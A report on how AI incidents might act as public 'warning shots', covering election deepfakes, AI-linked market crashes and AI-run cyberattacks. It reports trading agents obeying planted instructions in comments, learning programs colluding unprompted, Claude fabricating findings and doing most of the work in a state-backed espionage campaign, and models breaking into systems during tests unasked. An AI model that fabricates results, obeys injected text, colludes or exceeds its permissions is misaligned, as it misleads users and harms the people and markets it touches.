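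Talk of extinction doesn't seem to crowd out concern about smaller dangers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, which had more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, according to the Zurich research initiative DIZH. Reading about existential risk made people more aware of it but didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms such as discrimination, which they still considered more likely. This is mildly good news for campaigners who want to prepare the public for a warning shot.

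### Three nuclear accidents and the ozone hole

Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima all involved a technology that people dread and don't understand, and all three got enormous coverage. Governments responded to them very differently, so public attention alone can't explain their responses.

On 28 March 1979, a cooling malfunction, made worse by operators' mistakes, led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier, so people already had a picture of what might be happening. About 140,000 people left the area. A presidential commission prompted reforms in operator training and emergency planning, and by December the industry had set up its own inspection body. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own plants, but no treaty followed. The radiation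 hadn't crossed a border, and American regulators could fix the faults themselves.

The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had agreed on two binding conventions, one on notifying other countries of an accident and the other on helping countries respond to one. Contamination across Europe gave many countries a direct interest, and the Soviet silence showed the need for a rule on notification. Governments also had a ready forum in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had experts and treaty lawyers and of which the Soviet Union was already a member.

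The Fukushima accident in March 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding international action plan. The Chernobyl conventions had already filled the most obvious gap in international law, most of the damage was in Japan, and people could blame the tsunami. Germany reacted much more strongly. Its government had extended the lives of its reactors the year before, but within months of the accident it decided to close them all by 2022. Germany was unusually well prepared in both the solution stream, with an earlier phase-out law to return to, and the politics stream, with a large anti-nuclear movement.

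The ozone hole is different because it involved no accident. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Industry resisted regulation for a decade. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The United Nations Environment Programme had already built a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont, an important opponent, became a supporter because it had substitutes to sell. The protocol has since cut the use of ozone-depleting substances by 98% from 1990 levels.

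News of the ozone hole came suddenly, although the damage to the ozone layer had built up slowly. A striking enough published measurement might likewise create a focusing event for slow harms from AI. Still, the hole's influence on the ozone treaty is easy to overstate. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the negotiators left it aside because scientists hadn't yet established its cause.

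### Where the theory is weak

These cases are popular because their outcomes are interesting, and people who explain them already know how they ended. With only four events and at least as many possible explanations (harm across borders, an existing forum, an available solution, clear blame), it is easy to find a pattern. If Fukushima had produced a treaty, people could have explained that too by pointing to an experienced agency and a frightened public.

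Anyone who studies only the famous cases will overestimate how often dangerous events attract attention, because the events that nobody noticed are missing. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plant in the Urals, and the Soviet authorities evacuated about 10,000 people without telling the world why. The accident was more severe than Three Mile Island on the international scale for nuclear accidents, but few people outside the Soviet Union heard of it until an exiled scientist wrote about it in 1976. An AI developer that notices a serious incident and never reports it leaves the same kind of gap in the record.

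Attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public becomes alarmed about a newly discovered problem, gradually realises how much a solution would cost, and loses interest. A policy that takes three years to negotiate has to keep enough support to pass after public interest has faded.

It is also unclear how well the findings transfer to AI. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* notes that focusing events work differently across periods and policy areas, and Birkland's evidence came mostly from Congress in the late twentieth century. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) found little systematic research on how people's perceptions form. A survey about AI that records what people fear in one month can't show how much an accident would change their minds.

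### What the theory predicts for each type of event

- An election deepfake should get quick and heavy attention in the country that is voting, because impersonation already worries people. Its signal value is probably low, since most people know that fake videos exist, and parties will argue over who benefited.
- A market crash is sudden, and officials and the public learn of it together. It should be weak on dread. Bracy (2026), in *AI risks are here*, reported on a panel that considered failures of infrastructure and banking. Gill Whitehead, a visiting policy fellow at Oxford, told it that such failures could cost institutions and governments the public's trust, more than AI itself.
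- A cyberattack depends on what stops working. People think they understand hacking, so the public may treat even a large attack as more of the same unless it learns that AI acted with little human help. Security specialists could play the part that engineers play after earthquakes.
- A rogue agent or lab accident should have the highest signal value for the damage it does, like a small leak at a reactor. Its weakness is that the developer usually knows first.
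- A biosecurity near-miss combines high dread with an invisible, poorly understood danger. But a foiled plot leaves nothing to see, and the authorities may keep the details secret.
- A military accident can produce deaths and pictures. War is a familiar setting for both, however, and armed forces control much of the information, so the reaction should be strongest when the victims are civilians with a press and a government to speak for them.
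- Slow harms fail the test of suddenness and will mostly depend on statistics, or on one case that comes to stand for the rest. A child's death is the likeliest such case, given what Whitehead called society's "very low tolerance for harm to children".

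## Deepfake election crises

The feared crisis is that a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI, appears so close to an election that nobody can check it in time:

1. Someone makes a convincing fake of a candidate or a trusted news programme.
2. They release it in the last few days before the vote.
3. It spreads faster than journalists and officials can check it.
4. Some voters believe it and change their vote, or stay at home.
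5. The result is close enough for those voters to matter.
6. The losing side rejects the result, and a court has to decide what to do.

Deepfakes are now easy to make and to release late in a campaign. They usually don't cause a crisis, because either few people see them or many do but hardly any change their vote. No known deepfake has led to a disputed election result.

### Three late fakes

The Slovak case of 2023 came closest. On 28 September, two days before a parliamentary election, an audio recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist, Monika Tódová, how to rig the vote. Both said the conversation had never happened, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found signs of AI. But Slovakia bans campaigning for 48 hours before a vote, which made the recording awkward to rebut. Meta's rule against manipulated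 video on Facebook didn't cover audio.

The recording spread on Facebook and Telegram, where its reach is hard to measure. Šimečka's party lost by about five percentage points to the party of Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Some foreign commentators called it the first election swung by a deepfake. Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik, who studied the case in 2024, thought this was overstated and pointed to Slovaks' low trust in institutions and to years of pro-Russian disinformation, some of it repeated by politicians. The result stood. In spring 2024, Meta extended its rule to audio, and the European Commission issued guidelines asking large platforms to label deepfakes during elections.

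On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters got phone calls in a clone of Joe Biden's voice telling them to save their vote for November. State investigators estimated that there were between 5,000 and 25,000 calls. Steve Kramer, a consultant who had worked for one of Biden's rivals, had paid a magician $150 to make the audio. He later said he had intended it as a warning about how dangerous AI could be in politics. Biden won easily, and The American Prospect (2026) counts the call among that year's fakes that had limited impact.

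Regulators responded quickly but narrowly, treating the incident mainly as a problem with phone calls. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, ruled that an existing law on automated calls covered AI voices. It later fined Kramer $6 million, and the company that carried the calls paid $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

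In October 2025, a few days before Ireland's presidential election, a video on Facebook imitated a bulletin from the national broadcaster, RTÉ. It showed the favourite, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. It reached tens of thousands of people in the roughly six hours before Meta removed it. Connolly denounced the video, and the media regulator contacted Meta. Connolly won the election with 63% of the vote.

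The fake of Connolly withdrawing was easy to disprove because she only had to say that she was still running. The fake of Šimečka was harder to disprove because there is no public record to check a private conversation against. A plausible private remark is therefore probably the most dangerous thing to fake before a vote, and faking one requires only audio.

### The 2026 midterms

By the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns were using deepfakes openly. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads.

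The total is a poor measure of deception, because many of the ads weren't meant to fool anyone. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes ads that showed a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles as Batman and a candidate for governor of California as a gladiator. One of the nastier ads showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America", according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

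The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee made a realistic AI-generated video of James Talarico, the Democratic candidate in Texas, reading out social media posts he had written years before. The posts were real, and the video had an easily missed "AI-generated" label in a corner, according to The Express Tribune (2026). This hardly fits the feared sequence, because everyone knew who had made the ad and the committee had no need to hold it until the last weekend before the election.

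Talarico won, although he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that Republicans had suffered heavy losses up and down the ballot. These results are weak evidence about the ads' effect, because Republicans might have lost by more without them.

Strong defences don't explain why the crisis didn't happen. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) found that federal cooperation with the states and with industry had weakened before the vote. No federal law covered AI in elections, and *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes a large communication gap between election officials and AI companies. There were also attempts at deception. In late October, *Disinformation videos,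 likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (MPR News, 2026) described videos that misused real people's names and photographs to spread falsehoods about two Democratic Senate candidates.

### How far foreign operations spread

A month before the midterms, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two foreign campaigns that had used ChatGPT. Neither was mainly about the American vote. The Russian one, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. Its operators ran a fake research centre, staffed by local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. They used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*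 that some of the false claims spread widely enough to prompt official denials.

The Iranian campaign, Bogus Bylines, used seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. Most of the outlets were small or medium-sized, but one had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes or replies.

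NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that false stories placed in established outlets reached more people than fake accounts did. The operation that spread furthest began in Peru. Its Russian operators said they had posed as an education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. After a Polish news report about one event, a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

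This was the widest reach OpenAI had seen from such an operation, but AI contributed little to it. Impersonating an official is an old trick. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused.

Still, this went further than earlier operations had. In 2024 OpenAI found that its tools had not meaningfully increased the audience of the campaigns it caught. It rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6, and it put a later operation at 1, meaning that the operation stayed on one platform with no sign of wider spread. OpenAI can only describe the operations it catches, so the most careful ones may be missing.

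### Whether fakes change votes

People are bad at spotting deepfakes. In 2024, Alexander Diel and colleagues combined the results of 56 papers, with about 86,000 participants, and found that people judged correctly 55.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They did a little better with audio, at 62%. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026 and found that most also couldn't identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*).

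A deepfake can fool someone without changing their vote, though. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger showed Americans a deepfake of a made-up political scandal. More than 40% believed it, but about as many believed the same story when it was presented as text or audio. Researchers at Utah Valley University found that deepfakes swayed opinion as effectively as real media (KSL, *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*).

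In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on American campaigns. Their best estimate was that advertising and canvassing have no effect on which candidate people choose in a general election. A deepfake as persuasive as a genuine attack ad may therefore change almost nobody's vote, especially when most viewers already know which party they support.

Consistent with this, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European elections it studied in 2024, according to VICE. Small effects are hard to rule out, however. A fake that keeps people from voting also works differently from one meant to change their minds, and research on persuasion provides little evidence about the first kind.

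Labels on deepfakes may not help as much as legislators hope. In Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, said that people who see an ad showing a public figure doing something bad may keep disliking that person even if they know the ad is synthetic.

### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes also make it easier for politicians to dismiss real recordings and photographs as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit dishonest people get from this. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris was AI-generated. Nathaniel Persily, who studies election law at Stanford, told Axios that such false denials are a bigger worry than people being duped by deepfakes.

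Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They showed participants a real scandal involving a politician, either as text or on video. Some participants then read an invented response in which the politician called the story fake and either said it was hard to know what was true any more or blamed the opposition. Comparison groups got a different response, such as an apology, or none. The researchers then measured support for the politician.

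When the scandal was reported in text, both false denials raised support for the politician among opponents as well as supporters, and they worked better than apologising or staying silent. They mostly failed when the scandal was on video. Neither denial reduced people's general trust in the media.

The video result may not last, because the experiments took place before convincing fake video was cheap to make. GovConWire's *Iran &amp; US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* cites a 2023 University College Cork study in which some people were already dismissing genuine videos of the war in Ukraine as deepfakes.

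False denials could also weaken other kinds of warning shot. They work best against text, such as the leaked memo in *AI 2027*. A company could call such a memo a forgery, and it might take days to prove otherwise.

### How an election deepfake does as a warning shot

Election deepfakes get a lot of attention in the country that is voting, because reporters are already covering the campaign and the candidate in the fake has good reason to publicise it. Few people elsewhere notice. The Irish video was an important story in Ireland for a few days but a minor one in most other places.

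People readily accept that AI made a recording, but nobody can show that it changed an election's result, because a recount shows only how people voted, not why. People also tend to blame whoever made or spread the fake, such as Kramer, the Russians or the other party, and to treat AI as the tool.

Election deepfakes resonate weakly with the public, and probably less over time. Supporters of the candidate in the fake see an attack on democracy, while the other side sees a joke or an excuse for losing. New fakes also surprise few people. After hundreds of AI ads in one season, voters see another as ordinary campaigning. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports a March 2026 Marist poll in which 85% of Americans expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms.

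Deepfake election crises do best on timeliness. Election deepfakes arrived in 2023, before AI agents could do much, which left plenty of time to respond. At least 29 American states now restrict or ban AI in campaign ads. These laws address the harm people saw but would not slow the development of more capable systems.

### If a court annulled an election

One reason to take this type more seriously is that a single very close election would be enough. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. If a call like Kramer's had gone to 25,000 supporters of one candidate in such a race, and 3% of them had stayed home as a result, the candidate would have lost 750 votes, enough to change who won. Investigators could find the audio, the person who ordered it and the list of phone numbers called, and a court might order a new vote. People would remember the election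 for decades, and the losing side would have a strong reason to keep talking about AI.

Courts do annul elections, as Romania's constitutional court did in December 2024 after Călin Georgescu, a little-known far-right candidate, won the first round of the presidential election. Intelligence files described a coordinated TikTok campaign for him, and officials suspected Russian involvement. The American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked the decision as a sign that European governments were afraid of their own voters. People argued mainly about Russia, TikTok and the judges, and AI got little attention.

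A clear case of AI fraud would draw more attention to AI itself, but politicians would probably turn first to the laws they have already drafted on labelling, political advertising and social media.

Those laws would be reasonable, because an election deepfake is misuse. The software makes what its user asked for, and the tools of 2023 were good enough to make a convincing fake. Such a fake is about as likely whether or not engineers can keep very capable AI under control, so seeing one should hardly change anyone's estimate of the danger of losing control. It might reasonably lower their confidence in AI companies, since the Brennan Center could still get chatbots to produce fake election images weeks before the midterms. An AI system that started an influence campaign nobody had asked for would be much stronger evidence of that danger because it had acted without instructions, whether or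 not there was an election.

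## Financial market crashes linked to AI

A financial warning shot would be a sudden plunge in share or bond prices that AI caused or made much worse. Computer programs have placed most orders on large stock exchanges for well over a decade, usually by following fixed rules. Regulators now expect AI agents to devise and carry out trading strategies.

AI could contribute to a crash in three ways. Trading programs can react to one another in a loop, many firms can rely on similar models and sell together, and AI-generated fake news can set off selling. Each has a precedent, though most didn't involve AI.

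### Programs that react to one another

The best-documented loop is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. It centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, quote the official account and add their own analysis of who traded. The crash went roughly like this:

1. Share prices had been falling all day on bad economic news from Europe, and buyers were scarce.
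2. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. It sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and soon sold them again, often to each other. This raised the trading volume.
4. Because volume was higher, the fund company's program sold faster.
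5. As prices fell, other firms stopped buying. By 2:45:28, buy orders were down to less than 1% of their level that morning.
6. The exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and began to rise.

The E-mini fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23. Some individual shares had much larger swings. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

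The five-second pause is a small example of a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a steep fall so that people can check what is happening and buyers can return. It seems to have worked in 2010, but *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) leaves open whether it caused the recovery. The paper found that reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund arrived later and later during the crash. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label the trades as late, and the recovery started almost immediately. Traders may therefore have stopped buying because they couldn't trust the prices on their screens, and returned once they could. The paper calls this finding preliminary.

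### Who was to blame in 2010

The crash and recovery on 6 May 2010 took 36 minutes. Two American regulators, the CFTC for futures and the SEC for shares, released preliminary findings on 18 May and a full report on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit" and also pointed to the nervous market and the large sale.

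In a survey in late June, more than 80% of financial advisers to small investors blamed the Flash Crash mainly on an overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading. Politicians were also quick to blame algorithmic traders, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Kirilenko and his colleagues found that high-frequency traders had made the crash worse but hadn't caused it.

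Five years later the American government accused another suspect, the London trader Navinder Sarao, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing large orders to move the price while intending to cancel them. Aldrich and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash, because his orders were too far from the market price to have much effect. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud in November 2016, but his plea didn't settle what had caused the crash.

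In June 2010, before regulators had an explanation for the crash, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. The rule made sense whoever was to blame, so the dispute over blame hardly affected policy.

### One firm's faulty software

Knight Capital, an American broker, showed in 2012 that a single firm's program can do a lot of damage without any loop. An SEC investigation (2013) found that Knight had moved a section of code in 2005, which broke a function that it no longer used but had left in its system. In late July 2012, its staff installed new code incorrectly. When the market opened on 1 August, some customer orders triggered the broken function, which couldn't register that an order was complete and kept sending more orders.

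Over 45 minutes, the system sent more than 4 million orders into the market while trying to fill 212. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want in 80 companies, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in another 74, according to the SEC order. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them.

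The mistake cost Knight more than $460 million. A group of investors saved it from bankruptcy, and it later merged with a competitor, Getco, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. Share prices soon returned to normal. Fourteen months after the event, the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the orders they send to exchanges.

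An AI agent with direct access to an exchange could fail in a similar way. Knight's loss was enormous for the firm but fell mainly on its shareholders, and few people outside finance remember it, which suggests that the public would pay little attention to an AI failure of this kind.

### Many firms with similar models

A crash could also start with news that many AI systems read at once, such as an unexpected rise in interest rates. If the systems draw the same conclusion, they all try to sell. Falling prices then push other funds past their loss limits, which forces them to sell too. The selling stops when investors who think differently decide that prices are low enough to buy.

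Circuit breakers are less useful here, because systems that were all selling before a pause will probably still be selling after it. In March 2020, when investors were selling because of the pandemic, American exchanges halted all share trading on four days. On some of those days prices fell much further after the halt.

One might expect the errors of many AI traders to cancel out. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why they may not. They split each trader's order into a part that pushes the price towards the asset's true value and a leftover part. With N traders, the variance of the average leftover, a measure of how much it swings, is:

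variance of average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here σ² is the variance of one trader's leftover, and ρ is the average correlation between two traders' leftovers. The first term shrinks as more traders join, but the second doesn't, so it remains whenever ρ is above zero.

Researchers gave seven AI models 64 trading scenarios and estimated the variance of a single model (σ²) at 0.021 and the part that averaging cannot remove (ρσ²) at 0.010. If the models had been independent, averaging ten of them would have cut the variance to about 0.002. With the measured correlation, it would be about 0.011, roughly five times as much. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites an even stronger result from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were worth about 1.4 independent ones.

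Ross and colleagues also found that more capable models behaved more alike, and that coming from the same company made no significant difference. If so, telling banks to buy from different suppliers might achieve little. But they compared only seven models (21 pairs), several of them small and cheap, and the trend may not continue among the strongest models.

Firms have also sold at the same time without advanced AI. In August 2007, several American hedge funds with similar statistical strategies lost heavily over a few days, but the public hardly noticed. The losses probably happened because one of the funds had to sell quickly.

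The closest case in 2026 was in China, where technology shares swung violently in July. On 13 July, 187 shares fell by the exchanges' daily limit. Many commentators blamed quantitative funds, which trade using statistical models, but several large funds replied that they had steadied the market. *跌停潮之后* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site Huxiu, concluded that the funds hadn't started the fall, since technology shares were also falling in South Korea and the United States. But the funds used similar signals and loss limits, so several weeks of selling happened in a few days. No regulator appears to have blamed a 2026 crash on AI trading.

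### False news

Fake news can move prices even if it fools people or programs for only a few minutes. Once the first traders sell, others may take the falling price as confirmation that something is wrong. A quick denial from someone trustworthy usually ends the episode.

On 22 May 2023 an image that seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter. It was probably made with AI. One of the accounts that shared it had a paid verification badge and a name that suggested a link to Bloomberg, the financial news company. The Dow Jones index of 30 large American companies fell about 80 points, or 0.25%, in four minutes and recovered about three minutes later. The local fire department confirmed there had been no explosion.

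An older hoax had a larger effect without AI. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The Dow fell by about 1% before recovering within minutes. Posting under the name of a trusted news agency seems to have mattered more than the lack of a picture.

Both claims were easy to check because the buildings were in plain sight. A false report that customers were secretly withdrawing their money from a bank would be harder to disprove. It could also come true if enough customers believed it and withdrew their money.

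Ross and colleagues tested how false information affects AI traders. In their simulated market, an asset's true value went from 100 to 120 and then to 90. With accurate information, adding AI traders brought the price closer to the true value. The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments a round, all claiming that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only AI traders, the average gap between price and true value was then five to seven times as large as with random traders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model in that test, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time.

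The result is striking, but the test was harsh. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the test measured obedience to planted instructions as well as gullibility. Real traders would also see some reports that contradicted the comments.

### Whether AI traders herd or collude

Experiments have produced conflicting results on how prone AI traders are to bubbles. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders relied more on an asset's underlying value than people do, and didn't produce the large bubbles that human volunteers often create.

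Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found that how closely prices matched a share's value depended heavily on the AI model. They tested 14 models, mostly in markets of 20 traders that all ran on the same model. Each round, a share paid an average dividend of 0.7 and cash earned 5% interest, so a share was worth 0.7 ÷ 0.05 = 14. With DeepSeek V3, the price stayed almost exactly at 14. With GPT-4o Mini, it was typically off by about 10.

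Traders in these bubbles often wrote that the price was too high and that they planned to sell to someone else later. Bubbles shrank when instructions discouraged such reasoning and grew when instructions encouraged it. One version of Meta's Llama model produced severe bubbles while a newer one priced shares almost perfectly, so results for a model can go out of date quickly. The traders also couldn't borrow, so there was none of the forced selling that makes many real crashes worse.

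AI traders may also learn to collude. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) summarises work by Winston Dou and colleagues on trading programs that learn by trial and error. The programs kept their profits unusually high by reacting less to information than competitors normally would, though nobody had told them to cooperate and they couldn't communicate. Sometimes each program held back because the others would punish it for trading aggressively. In other cases, they had all mistakenly learned to trade too cautiously.

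Collusion of this kind would make trading more expensive for everyone else. It wouldn't look like a crash, but it would leave fewer orders in the market, which could make a later crash worse. Dou and Itay Goldstein have since found that AI speculators could coordinate to exploit investors who follow price trends, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026). If AI systems engineered a crash for profit without anyone instructing them to, that would be much closer to a loss of control than the 2010 crash was.

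### What regulators think

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By November 2026 he was warning that AI trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and leave fewer firms willing to trade (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

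Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) raised the possibility of kill switches that would stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on a simulated market with AI portfolio managers (BIS, *Project Logos*, 2026).

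Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a survey of British financial firms in which 80% of respondents used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set limits. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. These figures cover the firms' whole business, so the share that let agents trade freely may be even smaller. The Financial Policy Committee thinks firms still make limited use of agents in the most important financial functions.

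International bodies have also issued warnings. In July 2026 Tobias Adrian, a departing senior official at the International Monetary Fund, warned that AI could cause herding and flash crashes, according to *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026). A month later, three bodies called AI a threat to financial stability, including the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, lists their concerns as high share valuations, growing borrowing by small investors and weak cyber defences. The concern about valuations is about how much people pay for AI companies, regardless of what AI systems do.

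### A fall in AI companies' shares

In newspapers, an "AI crash" will usually mean a fall in the share prices of AI companies. Such a fall shows that investors doubt how much money these companies will make. It is not evidence that AI systems are dangerous, and could even reassure people who think the technology is mostly hype.

A crash could cause large losses. According to Dina (2026), in *‘Not everybody always wins’*, companies had issued about $450 billion of AI-related debt in 2026 by the start of October. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing of AI as increasingly complex and circular, which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. South Korea's stock market, which depends heavily on two makers of memory chips, has already fallen sharply. On 23 June its main index fell almost 10%, which triggered a 20-minute trading halt, and a month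 later it was 26% below its peak.

A lasting fall in share prices could slow AI development by making it harder for companies to raise money, even if nobody took it as a warning. Investors may also sell because they expect AI to work too well, as some did after the Citrini essay in February 2026. Drawing any conclusion about AI from a fall therefore requires knowing why investors sold, and headlines rarely make that clear.

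### How a market crash does as a warning shot

A market crash is very visible, at least to anyone who follows the news, because prices are public within seconds. But a flash crash can be over before most people hear of it. Someone who compared only the opening and closing prices on the day of the 2010 flash crash would have missed the worst of the fall.

A crash would be a weaker warning because it would be hard to attribute to AI. People will quickly blame computers, as they did in 2010, but "computers" could mean anything from an old sorting error to an AI agent. Investigators would have to reconstruct millions of orders from many firms, which would have good reason to blame each other. AI agents that write down their reasoning might make this easier. Ouyang and Sui found that their traders' written reasoning was a good guide to what the traders did next. Even so, an investigation would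 probably take months, and by then the market might have recovered and most people might have lost interest.

How much notice a crash would get depends mainly on how long the losses last. A recovery within the hour leaves few victims, especially if exchanges cancel the worst trades. A lasting crash that shrank people's pensions would be much more upsetting, but even that might not turn people against the technology. On 19 October 1987 the Dow fell 22.6%, partly because large investors used programs that sold automatically as prices fell, and it took almost two years to return to its earlier peak. A presidential commission reported within three months and exchanges introduced circuit breakers the following year, but trading by computer kept growing.

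A similar response seems likely after a crash linked to AI. Regulators already know how to write rules on trading pauses, testing and order limits. These rules could make markets safer, but they would not affect how companies develop more capable AI.

It is harder to say whether a crash would come early enough to serve as a warning. The technology doesn't need to be very advanced, since even GPT-4o Mini, released in 2024, could produce a bubble. But trading firms have a strong reason to be careful about giving agents control, because they would lose their own money if an agent made a mistake, as Knight did when its software failed. AI companies can keep building more capable systems in the meantime, so agents may become dangerous elsewhere before enough of them are trading to cause a crash.

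## Cyberattacks carried out by AI

Hackers have directed AI agents at real targets since at least 2025, mostly to steal data. The cyberattack people usually imagine as a warning shot is one where hackers use AI to shut off something everyone needs, such as water, electricity or fuel. AI models have also broken into outside systems during tests without anyone asking them to, but in the attacks discussed here, a person picked the victims.

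### Three campaigns in which AI did most of the work

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which the company published that November, describes about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into a handful of them. It banned the accounts and notified the victims and the authorities, but didn't name the victims publicly.

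Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as going from surveying a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes, or about 1% to 14% of the total time, and decided during those minutes to attack. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, including login details that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

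The next campaign took much more data. Between December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone used Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into nine Mexican government bodies. While testing new ways to watch hackers online, the Israeli start-up Gambit Security found publicly accessible records of the attacker's conversations with Claude, which revealed the break-ins. The stolen files included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, according to The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total must include companies, dead people or duplicates.

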